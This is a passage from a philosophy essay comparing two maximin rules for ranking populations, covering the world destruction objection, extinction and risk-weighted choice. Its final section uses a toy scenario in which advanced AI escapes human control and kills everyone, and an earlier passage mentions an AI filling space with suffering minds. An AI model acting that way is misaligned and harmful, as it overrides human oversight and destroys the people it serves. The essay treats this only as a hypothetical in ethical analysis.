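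The two rules need very different numbers of suffering minds to reach this result. If a trillion AI minds live at +80 and one more lives at −150, the total is almost 80 trillion, far more than in G. But ranking by the worst-off individual still puts this outcome below both M and extinction without successors.

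## The world destruction objection to ranking by the worst-off person

If a ranking covers only later lives and treats an empty future as neutral, extinction can rank above a future in which almost everyone lives well. Many philosophers think a theory must be wrong if it approves of painlessly ending all life to prevent suffering. This is called the *world destruction objection*.

### From Hedenius to Ord

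The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius published the objection in 1955, as a problem for his own view. Knutsson (2019) writes in *The world destruction argument* that Hedenius judged acts by their consequences and thought no amount of good could make up for some evils.

An English version followed three years later. Karl Popper had proposed that people aim for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive would suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is bound to reduce suffering. If only suffering matters, the ruler has a duty to use it, but Smart thought we would surely call this wicked. The same reasoning would make a painless murder a benefit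 to its victim. Even a painful murder might be justified, since the toothache and illness ahead of a man usually outweigh the brief pain of being stabbed.

Smart admitted that the example doesn't quite work against Popper, who also had principles about tolerance and resisting tyranny, because a "benevolent world-exploder" might count as a tyrant. But Smart thought the case against well-meaning tyrants is that they cause misery in the long run, which doesn't apply if the explosion leaves no one alive to suffer.

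In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord revived the objection for friends who called themselves negative utilitarians, meaning that they aimed only or mainly to minimise suffering. He wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even by violent means, because everyday life contains far more suffering than the destruction would cause. He also reported that Popper had answered Smart that minimising suffering was only a rule of thumb for public policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* disputes this account, since Popper listed the reduction of suffering among the most important principles of ethics.

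Hedenius, Smart and Ord were attacking theories on which happiness cannot outweigh suffering, or cannot outweigh the worst suffering. Worst-off-person maximin instead gives absolute weight to the worst-off person, whose happiness counts as much as their suffering. But a similar argument applies to it.

### The argument in steps

1. An empty future is better than any future that contains a life below the neutral level.
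2. Every realistic future contains such a life.
3. One ought to bring about the best outcome one can.
4. So one ought to end all life painlessly if one could.
5. But it is false that one ought to do this.

Premises 1 to 3 lead to step 4, so anyone who accepts premise 5 has to give up at least one of the first three. The critic gives up premise 1, and maximin with it.

Smart's weapon is a stronger objection to negative utilitarianism than to maximin. A painless death prevents whatever suffering the victim had ahead, so it can only lower total suffering. Under maximin, someone who is killed still counts, because they have lived. Killing them only changes how good their life was as a whole, usually for the worse. Killing everyone therefore raises the minimum mainly by preventing new people from being born, and making everyone infertile would do that too.

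If the worst life is the same either way, maximin ranks the killing and the infertility equally. If nobody would gain from dying early, leximin breaks the tie in favour of infertility, because the killing deprives people of good years. Ord remarks in passing that all supporters of maximin have moved to leximin. If so, the argument shows only that they should kill everyone when there is no gentler way to prevent further births, which is still a terrible conclusion.

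### Can the defender refuse to rank an empty future?

Premise 1 follows from maximin only if past lives don't count and an empty future has a value of zero or more. If past lives do count, extinction ties with most futures, because someone has already had a terrible life. If the defender leaves an empty future unranked, it is neither better nor worse than any other. In both cases, maximin no longer implies a duty to end the world.

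The ranking then provides no reason against ending the world. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative has a better outcome, the ruler may use the weapon even when the alternative is G, in which ten billion people live at +80. This permission is hardly easier to accept than a duty to destroy a worse future.

Refusing to rank an empty future is also a problem when the alternative is a future of lives not worth living. Da Silva (2015) finds it implausible to deny that, other things being equal, one should choose extinction now over a million years of such lives. Everyone in M lives at −99, so a defender of the refusal may want to make an exception and rank an empty future above M.

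But the exception can't apply only to M. F, where only one person suffers terribly, ranks below M, so anything that ranks above M must also rank above F. A supporter of maximin who considers only later lives and agrees with Da Silva about M must therefore also prefer an empty future to F.

### Which lives are not worth living?

Premise 2 is a factual claim that is very hard to deny. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts, 2025) discusses an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which we can populate a distant planet with a very large number of people. McMahan considers it "statistically certain" that many of them would have lives well worth living and that a smaller number would have bad lives. The same is presumably true of any large population on Earth.

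A defender can reply that bad lives are much rarer than lives with bad periods. Someone who spends five years in severe depression and otherwise lives well might have a lifetime welfare of +40. The lives most clearly below neutral contain little except suffering, such as the life of a child who is in pain from birth and dies young.

How rare such lives are depends partly on whether later happiness makes up for early pain. McMahan (2024) argues in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* that pleasure soon afterwards can compensate an infant for pain, but that happiness at age 30 cannot. Hardly any memories, beliefs or character traits connect the infant with the adult, so for this purpose the adult is like a different individual. McMahan is replying to Christopher Belshaw, who holds that no later pleasure, even one an hour afterwards, offsets an infant's pain, because an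 infant cannot yet want to go on living.

Suppose someone's infancy is worth −10 and the rest of their life +70, for a total of +60. If nothing later can compensate the infant, a supporter of maximin has some reason to count the infancy separately, at −10. Premise 2 would then be true of any future in which even one baby has a painful start and no pleasure soon enough to make up for it.

One could divide lives even further, into moments. The Center for Reducing Suffering's critique quotes a principle from the philosopher Joseph Mendola, that we should improve "the worst-off moment of phenomenal experience in the world". Any future with a headache contains a moment below neutral. Ranking worlds by whole lives is therefore a substantial choice, and it protects maximin from much of the objection.

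If animals count, premise 2 is even harder to deny. Knutsson reports that the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields estimated the lifetime welfare of farm animals in the United States on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7, and pigs −2 and −5. They disagreed sharply about chickens raised for meat, with scores of 3 and −8. These are only two people's judgments, but the premise is true if even one hen's life is below neutral.

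Bad lives might eventually disappear. In *The Pinprick Argument* (BLTC Research, 2005), the philosopher David Pearce speculates that biotechnology could replace suffering with varying degrees of well-being, perhaps by the end of the next century. This would make the future vastly better, but it wouldn't make premise 2 false. The minimum covers everyone who lives from now on, so if one child lives at −1 next year, the rule ranks that future below an empty one, even if a million years of bliss follow.

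### Elimination and Paradise with Suffering

The defender does better in a comparison with negative utilitarianism, here in its strict form, which gives happiness no weight. Knutsson describes two cases that critics use against that theory:

- *Elimination*: someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth.
- *Paradise with Suffering*: the world has become a paradise but would still contain some suffering, possibly mild and brief, and someone can kill everyone in it instantly and painlessly.

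Negative utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right in both cases. Under worst-off-person maximin, whether the killing would be right depends on how the worst-off person's whole life goes. The next table compares several futures with an empty one, which is set at zero, and counts only later lives.

| Future | Better by negative utilitarianism | Better by worst-off-person maximin |
|---|---|---|
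| Everyone at +80, with no suffering | neither | this future |
| Everyone at +80, with occasional headaches | the empty future | this future |
| Everyone at +1, with much pain and slightly more happiness | the empty future | this future |
| One person at −1 and ten billion at +80 | the empty future | the empty future |
| Everyone at −99 | the empty future | the empty future |

Maximin therefore ranks a paradise in which everybody has some pain but a good life above an empty future. On these assumptions, whenever maximin ranks an empty future above a populated one, negative utilitarianism does too, because a life below neutral must contain some suffering. This advantage depends on setting the value of the empty future at zero. If its value were plus infinity instead, maximin would rank it above even a paradise without suffering, while negative utilitarianism would still rank the two equally.

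The ranking in the fourth row of the table is very hard to defend. The person at −1 may have many happy days and only slightly more bad ones, and ten billion others have excellent lives, yet maximin ranks this future below one with nobody in it.

Ord imagines someone in a utopia who pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, a pain that the pleasure of smelling the rose already outweighs. Some negative utilitarians would have to give up everything good about the utopia to prevent that pinprick. Maximin has no such implication when the person's life is at +80. But suppose that one life in the utopia is exactly neutral, so that maximin ranks the utopia equal to an empty future. If that person then suffers a pinprick that nothing offsets, maximin ranks the utopia below the empty future.

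When extinction isn't an option, maximin can be more extreme than negative utilitarianism. Negative utilitarians prefer F to M because far fewer people suffer in F, but maximin ranks M higher.

### Better outcomes and permissible acts

A defender who accepts that an empty future would be better can still deny premise 3, that one ought to bring about the best outcome. Arrhenius's reply to Fehige relied on the same distinction between what is better and what is obligatory. Roberts gives an example in which a permissible choice leads to a worse outcome. Your child will have a lifetime welfare of zero if you do nothing. You could instead act in a way that would very probably give the child a much better life but has a small chance of making it far worse than no life at all. Taking the risk is plausibly permissible, even if the outcome turns out to be worse than if you had done nothing.

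Roberts applies this to McMahan's distant planet. Suppose each person there would have a 99 per cent chance of living at +10 and a 1 per cent chance of living at −10. Each person's expected level is then +9.8. Roberts concludes that we may populate the planet because doing so is a good gamble for each person, not because the happy people make up for the miserable ones. Roberts still considers the resulting world worse than one in which these people never exist.

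This reply suits a supporter of maximin who ranks choices by the lowest expected welfare. If the planet is populated, the lowest expected welfare is +9.8, although the lowest actual welfare will almost certainly be −10. The reply is weaker if people's chances are unequal. If doctors can tell in advance that any child of certain parents would inherit a dreadful disease, that child's expected welfare is negative, so this rule again favours an empty future over one that includes the child.

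Even if Roberts's reply works, it shows only that people may carry on, not that destroying the world would be wrong. To show that, the defender needs a further principle about acts. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, looks for one in contractualism, on which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. On this view, causing extinction is wrong because of the pain, deaths and psychological trauma of existing people, not because millions would never be born or civilisation would be lost. Smart's ruler would cause no pain but would still kill everyone, so the act would be wrong.

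Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, adds a principle of autonomy to negative utilitarianism. Häyry holds that people need to run their own lives as well as avoid suffering, and that frustrating either need is equally bad. Nobody may therefore press a "Big Red Button" that would make humankind vanish against its will. If everyone freely agreed to die out, Häyry thinks this would be wise but not a duty. But the people who will have the worst lives, such as someone born next century into lifelong agony, are not among those who agree to continue.

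Principles like these give the right answer about the weapon, and a supporter of maximin can adopt one. But they don't change the ranking. If an asteroid will kill everyone instantly unless someone deflects it, a ban on killing doesn't apply, because leaving the asteroid alone isn't killing. And if the ranking places an empty future higher, it gives people a reason to let the asteroid hit.

Finneron-Burns's contractualist could insist on deflecting the asteroid for the sake of the people it would kill. If the asteroid instead carried a substance that made everyone permanently infertile without distressing them, that reason would disappear too. Only the future itself would be left to consider, and the answer would depend on premise 1.

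### Does the difference principle endorse extinction?

Rawls's own principle has a further defence, because it governs institutions and not acts in general. *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, led to an exchange about exactly this. One commenter thought that the difference principle would endorse extinction, with three exceptions:

- people can guarantee in some other way that no future life will be worse than nonexistence;
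- the process of dying out would produce worse lives than any that would otherwise follow;
- humanity's survival prevents worse lives elsewhere, for example among animals or aliens.

Another participant replied that the principle can be read broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, it forbids any act that helps cause an unjust inequality, including having a child who turns out to be badly off, so it might forbid almost every act. On the narrow reading, it applies only to laws and institutions that predictably lead to such inequalities. The first commenter answered that some future people will probably have bad lives, so extinction would mean fewer people near the bottom.

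The narrow reading is much closer to Rawls. The difference principle concerns the prospects of the least advantaged group, not its size, so it doesn't demand having fewer people near the bottom.

Restricting the principle to institutions doesn't fully answer the objection, because a state could try to end humanity by law. Rawls counted the family as part of the basic structure, so rules about having children might fall within the principle's scope. But his theory puts the equal basic liberties first, and a law that forced people to be childless would very plausibly violate them, however much it improved the position of the worst-off. Worst-off-person maximin includes no such liberties, so its supporters can't give this answer.

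The forum post raises a possibility that would bring the problem back. The philosopher Jane English argued in 1977 that the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance should come from different generations, so that they would agree to save for later ones. The post suggests also including possible people, who may never exist, and assuming that they prefer a good life to none. It expects them to favour a large future population, as far as the difference principle allows.

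That would be a reasonable choice for people who weigh their chances, but not for people who follow maximin. If maximin followers count never existing as zero, they would reason like Kavka's guardian and choose to have no more people if even one of them would live at −100.

### How bad would extinction be?

Premise 5 denies that one ought to end all life if one could do so painlessly. McMahan holds a much stronger view, that human extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. Roberts calls this the *extinction intuition*. McMahan defends it with an example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which everyone takes a pill that makes their own lives as good as possible but leaves them infertile. The welfare levels below are Roberts's.

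| | Many people don't take the pill | Everyone takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | +8 | +10 |
| Many future people | +10 | never exist |

McMahan thinks taking the pill makes things worse, and that this must be because of the people who would have had good lives. Roberts agrees that possible people matter for their own sake and that a good life is a benefit to the person who has it. But McMahan also needs to show that missing out on existence counts against an outcome just as an ordinary loss does.

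Roberts offers an alternative, the *loss distinction thesis*, on which a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it at some time. A child's misery counts against the world where the child lives, but the happiness a child would have had doesn't count against a world where that child is never born. If this is right, extinction that harms no one may be no worse than survival.

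Maximin goes further than Roberts in the pill case. If these are the only people who ever live, the lowest welfare is +10 when everyone takes the pill and +8 when they don't. Maximin therefore ranks the outcome with the pill higher, although nobody in the other outcome has a bad life. Where it ranks the empty world makes no difference, because neither outcome is empty. Only a version that gives extra weight to larger populations, as Zuber's rules can, might reverse the order.

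Premise 5 doesn't depend on who is right about the pill. The people whom Smart's ruler would kill exist, and most of them would lose good years. Those losses count against using the weapon even under the loss distinction thesis. One can therefore be neutral about whether humanity continues and still think killing everyone is wrong.

Surveys suggest that most people consider extinction bad, for more than one reason. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good or bad.

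| Survey | Participants | Bad | Good | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first survey | 185 | 68.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| China | 143 | 69.9% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| United States, second survey | 251 | 66.1% | 6.8% | 27.1% |

Most participants imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, so these figures are weak evidence about how people judge a painless end. However, Coleman and colleagues also found that, on average, people judged extinction bad even without suffering, though worse if it was painful. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

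Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied 2,507 people drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought human extinction should be prevented, but they generally didn't consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that almost wipes out humanity but from which it recovers. More of them considered extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. This suggests that many people's judgments depend at least as much on the deaths in a catastrophe as on the loss of everyone who might have lived later. In that respect they are closer to Roberts's view than to McMahan's.

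The surveys count against premise 1 more directly than they support premise 5. Participants were asked how good or bad an outcome would be, not whether anyone may bring it about. They presumably knew that some future people will have terrible lives, yet fewer than one in ten thought extinction would be good.

Some philosophers do welcome the idea of human extinction. Mogensen quotes David Benatar's claim that it would be better if there were no more people, or even no more conscious life. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor suggested that, from the standpoint of other living things, the reaction to our extinction would most likely be "Good riddance!" Neither statement implies that anyone should kill everyone, so both are compatible with premise 5.

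Knutsson comes closer to rejecting that premise. He argues that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples are putting down an injured animal and a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill. He also denies that any experience is positive, so on his view the dead lose no happiness.

His examples differ from world destruction because the injured animal is itself suffering and the attacker is himself the threat. In F, almost all of the ten billion people the ruler would kill are neither suffering terribly nor threatening anyone. The ruler would kill them to prevent someone else's bad life. Denying that their own lives contain anything good would make this easier to accept, but it would also remove what distinguishes maximin from negative utilitarianism. If no life can be better than neutral, any suffering puts a life below neutral,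 and maximin no longer rules out destroying Paradise with Suffering.

### Rejecting destruction in practice

Many people who think that no world is better than an empty one still oppose trying to bring an empty world about. Pearce points out that planning the end of all sentient life could not be painless, because even considering it would cause distress. A negative utilitarian may privately believe that it would have been better if the world had never existed, but Pearce treats that as a separate issue. The Center for Reducing Suffering reports Teo Ajantaival's argument that we should distinguish what a view implies in theory from what it implies in practice.

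Knutsson lists several practical considerations:

- People who want to reduce suffering achieve more by compromising with others than by threatening what others value.
- If only humans died, there might be more wild animals that suffer, and nobody left to help them.
- Beings that suffer could evolve again.
- An attempt that used advanced AI might fill space with new minds, some of them suffering.

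He also mentions considerations on the other side, such as the suffering that humans might spread through space.

A related reply is that people should develop firm habits of not killing rather than calculate in each case, because such habits have the best results overall. Knutsson doesn't think this answers the objection. If the best act is the right one, killing everyone could still be right even though a person with good habits would refuse. The best habits may also differ between people, and a president might do better to be ready for extreme cases. And if calculation is ever appropriate, it surely is when the fate of the world is at stake.

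Practical replies do not affect step 4, because it concerns what one ought to do if one *could* end all life painlessly. How well they work as real-world advice depends on which lives the ranking includes. Suppose the worst future life will be at −100 if humanity survives. An attempt to end all life has a 90 per cent chance of success, but failure would leave someone at −150.

If only later lives count and an empty future is worth zero, the expected lowest welfare is −15 for the attempt and −100 for leaving the world alone. Failure would have to leave someone below −1,000 to make leaving the world alone the better choice. If past lives also count and the worst of them was at −100, success brings no improvement and failure makes things worse, so the expected lowest welfare of the attempt falls to −105, against −100 for leaving the world alone. A supporter who compares the lowest welfare each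 choice could lead to would reject the attempt in both cases, because failure would leave someone at −150.

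## Whether ranking by the worst total outcome escapes the objection

Worst-state maximin ranks F, where one person lives at −100 and everyone else at +80, far above an empty future, because F's total is almost 800 billion. A single tormented life therefore can't make the rule favour the end of the world, but an unlikely outcome with a negative total can.

### A certain end against an uncertain future

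Suppose people can let humanity die out painlessly by having no more children, and that this is certain to work. If they keep having children instead, the future will be G (everyone at +80) in one state and M (everyone at −99) in another. The totals below count only later lives.

1. Continuing leads to a total of 800 billion or −990 billion, so its lowest total is −990 billion.
2. Dying out leads to an empty future in both states, with the same total as E, so its lowest total is 0.
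3. Since 0 is more than −990 billion, dying out ranks higher.

The proof doesn't use the probability of M, so the result is the same whether that probability is 60 per cent or one in a billion. The proof also covers any number of options. If every alternative to extinction has a negative total in at least one state, the lowest total of each is below zero, and extinction ranks first.

Past lives don't affect the ranking if their total is the same in every state. Killing people painlessly could also rank first, because the loss of 240 billion from eight billion early deaths in the earlier example still leaves extinction well above −990 billion.

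An option that led to D in every state would beat extinction, because its lowest total is +10 billion. But an option can't beat extinction if any possible state, however improbable, has a negative total. It is hard to think of a policy for the next thousand years that rules out every such state.

Expected total welfare gives a very different answer. If the chance of M is q, the expected total of continuing is 800 − 1,790q billion, which stays positive until q reaches about 44.7 per cent. A one-in-a-billion chance of M lowers the expected total by 1,790, about as much as moving ten people from +80 to −99.

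The next table compares dying out with four possible futures. Dying out counts as zero, and the column for worst-off-person maximin uses the expected lowest welfare.

| If humanity continues | Better by worst-off-person maximin | Better by worst-state maximin | Better by expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F for certain | dying out | continuing | continuing |
| G, with a one-in-a-billion chance of M | continuing | dying out | continuing |
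| F, with a one-in-a-billion chance of M | dying out | dying out | continuing |
| M for certain | dying out | dying out | dying out |

Worst-off-person maximin ranks a future as worse than no future if anyone actually has a life below the neutral level, while worst-state maximin does so if any possible outcome has a total below zero, even if that outcome never happens. The third row is closest to our situation, since some future lives will surely be bad and nobody can rule out a terrible total.

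### How much caution leads to this result?

Milder forms of caution can also favour extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) challenges longtermists, who think the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and make it a good one. He imagines a donor choosing between a Happy Future Fund, which makes extinction slightly less likely, and a Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end for humanity. His model has four futures, valued in years of extremely happy life.

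| Future | Value | Current probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Either donation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The Happy Future Fund is clearly better by expected value, adding the equivalent of about a billion extremely happy years.

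Pettigrew then applies the philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*. This starts with the value of the worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, it adds the size of the step multiplied by pᵏ, where p is the probability of doing at least that well. When k is 1, the result is ordinary expected value, and a higher k means more caution. At k = 1.5, for example, an even chance of seeing 100 new bird species or none is worth about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

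The Quiet End Foundation becomes the better choice at roughly that moderate level of caution. Mogensen calculates that, with the same figures, extinction itself ranks above survival once k exceeds about 1.38. Pettigrew leaves open whether we should accept the conclusion or give up one of the longtermists' assumptions.

Worst-state maximin is the limiting case of this method. For the gamble on G or M, the risk-weighted total is −990 + 1,790 × (1 − q)ᵏ billion. As k grows without limit, the second term approaches zero for any q above zero, which leaves the worst total, −990 billion.

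However, rejecting this gamble takes far more caution than favouring extinction does in Pettigrew's model. k must be above about 5.6 if the chance of M is 10 per cent, and above about 590 million if it is one in a billion. Moderate caution is enough in Pettigrew's model because the best future is also very unlikely there. At k = 1.5, the weight on the happy future falls by a factor of more than 300, while the weight on the miserable one rises by half. His result therefore gives little support to worst-state maximin's verdict when a very good future is almost certain.

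### When the end is not guaranteed

Real ways of causing extinction are neither certain to work nor painless. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement expects to fail, because success would require everyone's cooperation and no accidents. Faster methods, such as preparing for a war with nuclear and biological weapons or rushing to develop dangerous AI, could leave survivors in a worse world.

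Under worst-state maximin, if an attempt to end humanity might fail and lead to M, its worst total is −990 billion, the same as for continuing. If failure could lead to something worse than M, continuing ranks higher. An attempt that used advanced AI could have an especially low worst total, because Knutsson mentions a risk that the AI would fill space with suffering minds.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that people who fear a miserable future should work directly on its possible causes, such as permanent totalitarianism and factory farming. They say that, for any given reduction in the chance of misery, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely. This is a good reply to Pettigrew, but a follower of worst-state maximin can't use it unless the work removes every state with a negative total. Lowering the chance of M from 10 per cent to one in a billion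 still leaves the lowest total at −990 billion.

A reply by Mogensen fails for a similar reason. He adds uncertainty about life elsewhere in the universe to Pettigrew's model, with a 20 per cent chance that the total welfare of that life is −10²⁵ and a 20 per cent chance that it is 10²⁵. The fate of the Earth changes such totals only slightly, so survival ranks higher even for some very cautious choosers, with k as high as 21. Under worst-state maximin, the −10²⁵ is part of the worst case for both options and cancels out, but survival could lower the total in that case by another 10¹⁹, so extinction ranks higher.

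### Knutsson's parity argument

Critics who use the world destruction objection against negative utilitarianism often prefer *traditional utilitarianism*, on which an act is right if no alternative leads to a greater total of welfare. Knutsson argues that this preference needs some other justification, because similar objections to traditional utilitarianism are at least as persuasive. He gives three cases:

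- *Traditional Utilitarian Elimination*: the total of future welfare will be negative if humans or other sentient beings continue to exist, and someone can kill them all painlessly.
- *Suboptimal Earth*: someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, perhaps genetically modified animals or sentient machines, so that the future total is at least slightly greater.
- *Suboptimal Paradise*: the world is a paradise with no suffering, and someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings whose total welfare is at least slightly greater.

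Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right in all three. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who described a "Replacement Argument" against utilitarianism in 1984. Knutsson remarks that academics have barely mentioned this argument since, though they still cite the objection to negative utilitarianism.

All three cases also apply to worst-state maximin if the outcomes are certain, because the rule then ranks options by their totals. In a version of Suboptimal Paradise, the ten billion people in G are halfway through their lives and would each end up at +40 if someone killed them now. Their replacements would have a combined welfare of 401 billion. The total would rise from 800 billion to 801 billion, so the rule ranks the killing higher.

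Uncertainty affects the cases differently. It makes Traditional Utilitarian Elimination much easier to set up. J. J. C. Smart thought that a classical utilitarian would destroy the world only if they shared Schopenhauer's pessimism. A follower of worst-state maximin could destroy it even when almost sure that the future will be wonderful.

The two replacement cases are harder to set up if the replacements might not be conscious. In the example above, the lowest possible total after the killing would then be 400 billion, compared with 800 billion if the paradise is secure, so worst-state maximin forbids the killing even if the new beings are very probably conscious. But if the paradise could turn into M, the rule would favour replacing its inhabitants with a single creature certain to live at +1.

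#### Is the comparison fair?

Defenders of traditional utilitarianism might say that it at least recommends killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson replies that this means little without some way of counting possible situations. In some cases, only traditional utilitarianism recommends the killing, such as when the replacements would suffer more in total than the people they replaced, but their extra happiness would outweigh the extra suffering. He finds it worse to kill people for the sake of new happy beings than to kill them to prevent suffering.

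Defenders also can't easily dismiss intuitions about such strange cases. In an appendix he cut from the published article, Knutsson considers the suggestion that people can't imagine how happy or numerous the replacements would be. A negative utilitarian can say the same about future suffering. Both sides could also describe their cases with fewer beings and ordinary levels of welfare.

A better answer is to remove the killing from the cases and compare only the worlds. Suboptimal Paradise then compares two paradises, one slightly better than the other, and ranking the better one higher isn't shocking. Paradise with Suffering, the corresponding case against negative utilitarianism, compares a paradise that contains some mild pain with a world that has nobody in it. Ranking the empty world higher is still shocking. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics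 Valorize the Void?*, the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell thinks utopia is so clearly better than a void that any adequate moral theory should recognise it.

Knutsson sets this question aside. He focuses on killing because critics have long used it to portray negative utilitarians as dangerous fanatics, and he treats the weight negative utilitarians give to suffering as a separate issue. His argument about killing succeeds. Someone who thinks an act is right whenever it leads to the greatest total can't reject negative utilitarianism merely because it sometimes recommends killing everyone. But this doesn't make the two ways of ranking worlds equally plausible. A ban on killing would deal with most of what is wrong in the replacement cases, but it wouldn't make it plausible that an empty world is better than a paradise.

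This answer works for worst-state maximin only when the outcomes are certain. The rule then ranks G and even F above an empty future, as Chappell would want. But if there is any chance of M, it ranks a guaranteed empty future above an almost guaranteed utopia, even though neither option involves killing.

### Adding value to survival

One possible repair is to give humanity's survival a value V beyond the welfare of the people who live. M then scores −990 billion + V. If V is less than 990 billion, M is still worse than extinction, so certain extinction still ranks above the gamble on G or M. If V is more than 990 billion, the gamble ranks higher, but only because a world where everyone lives in misery now ranks above an empty one.

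Mogensen discusses a view of this kind, which G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick have defended in different forms. On this view, we should preserve valuable things for their own sake rather than replace them with something better, and humanity is one of those things. Mogensen thinks any minimally plausible moral outlook must still prefer extinction if enough future lives would be horrible. He also doubts that humanity deserves this protection, given its capacity for profound evil.

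The extra value could instead depend on what people do with their existence. Pettigrew favours this approach because he thinks humans are valuable for their potential to create, love and make one another happy, and they fail to fulfil that potential in a miserable future. The approach also answers a complaint by Owen Clifton, summarised by Queen's University, that a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia, so totals can't explain why losing the utopia would be terrible and losing the dystopia would not.

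Under worst-state maximin, however, this version doesn't affect the choice between extinction and the gamble, because it raises the score of G but leaves M at −990 billion. It can change the choice for people who are only moderately cautious, but not always. In Pettigrew's model, a donor with k = 1.6 still prefers the Quiet End Foundation even if the extra value makes the long happy future eight times as good.

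Adding values to a theory can also produce new versions of Knutsson's cases. He imagines a theory that counts beauty as well as welfare and treats courage as a virtue. It might imply that someone should destroy the world and replace it with a happier and more beautiful one, if they did so courageously.

### Forbidding the killing

A ban on killing removes the forbidden options before anyone ranks the rest. It gives the right result in Suboptimal Earth and Suboptimal Paradise, and it would stop someone from killing everyone to avoid a tiny chance of M. But as with worst-off-person maximin, the ban doesn't change the ranking itself, so worst-state maximin would still favour dying out by having no children over an almost certain G.

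A duty to earlier generations might fill this gap. Pettigrew considers the argument that they worked and made sacrifices on the understanding that humanity would continue, so ending it would wrong them. He answers that they wanted humanity to continue in a good way, so the duty doesn't rule out extinction as a way of avoiding universal misery.

That is convincing if M is certain. But if M has a one-in-a-billion chance and the future will otherwise be G, our ancestors would surely have wanted us to continue. The duty could then rule out extinction in just the case where worst-state maximin looks worst. However, to know when the duty applies, we need to know roughly how likely M is, which worst-state maximin ignores.

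### Ranking extinction last

The simplest fix is to stipulate that extinction is worse than every other outcome. Certain extinction could then never rank above an option that might avoid it. But M, where ten billion people all live at −99, would also rank above an empty future, as would a world with a thousand times as many people, all suffering even more.

The consequences are even worse when extinction is only a possibility. Suppose one option leads to M for certain, while another leads to G but carries a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. The second option's worst case is worse, so worst-state maximin favours the first, which guarantees misery for everyone. If every option carries some risk of extinction, they all have the same worst case and the rule gives no guidance.

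A less extreme value for extinction doesn't solve the problem. Setting it at −500 billion has the same effect as adding 500 billion to every future in which humanity survives, so M is still worse than extinction and certain extinction still ranks above the gamble. In general, if extinction is better than the worst possible result of continuing, worst-state maximin favours certain extinction. If extinction is worse, that result ranks above an empty future, however miserable the result is. This holds whether we rank outcomes by total welfare or in some other way.

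Someone who thinks M is worse than an empty future, but that a tiny chance of M is no reason to give up G, must therefore change the rule for choosing under risk. Gardiner's restricted version avoids the result because it applies only when the chooser has little to gain beyond the guaranteed minimum, and G is far better than an empty future. But it then gives no answer here, and a replacement that gives the intuitive answer must depend on how likely M is.

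## What each rule says about building or pausing advanced AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) becomes relative to people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month, Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, proposed laws that would slow AI development without stopping it.

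A much simpler choice shows how the two maximin rules can differ on such limits. Suppose people must either build advanced AI or permanently pause its development. If they build it and stay in control, the future is G, where everyone lives at +80. If they build it and lose control, the AI kills everyone and the future is E, with nobody in it. If they pause, the future is certain to be F, where one person lives at −100 and everyone else at +80. Only people not yet born count, and E has the neutral value of 0.

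| | Control succeeds | Control fails | Lowest individual welfare in any state | Lowest total in any state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | G | E | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | F | F | −100 | about 800 billion |

Worst-off-person maximin ranks outcomes, not options, so the table scores each option by the worst-off person in any of its possible outcomes. Building scores 0 and pausing scores −100, so the rule favours building, because it ranks extinction (E) above a world with one tormented life (F). Worst-state maximin favours pausing, because its lowest possible total is almost 800 billion (F), while building's is 0 (E).

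This disagreement has little to do with attitudes to risk. Both possible outcomes of building, G and E, rank above F by their worst-off person, so that ranking favours building even if it is certain to kill everyone. Ranking by total favours pausing almost as firmly, because G's total is only 180 higher than F's. Pausing therefore has the higher expected total unless the chance of extinction is below about one in 4.4 billion.

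Each verdict depends on a generous assumption. Building does well under the worst-off-person rule because G contains no bad lives, but a real success would take time to help people, and some children would probably be born into terrible lives before it did. If success leads to F instead of G, the two options tie at −100. Comparing expected lowest welfare breaks the tie in favour of building, and building scores better the likelier it is to kill everyone. It scores −99 with a 1 per cent chance of extinction and −50 with a 50 per cent chance.

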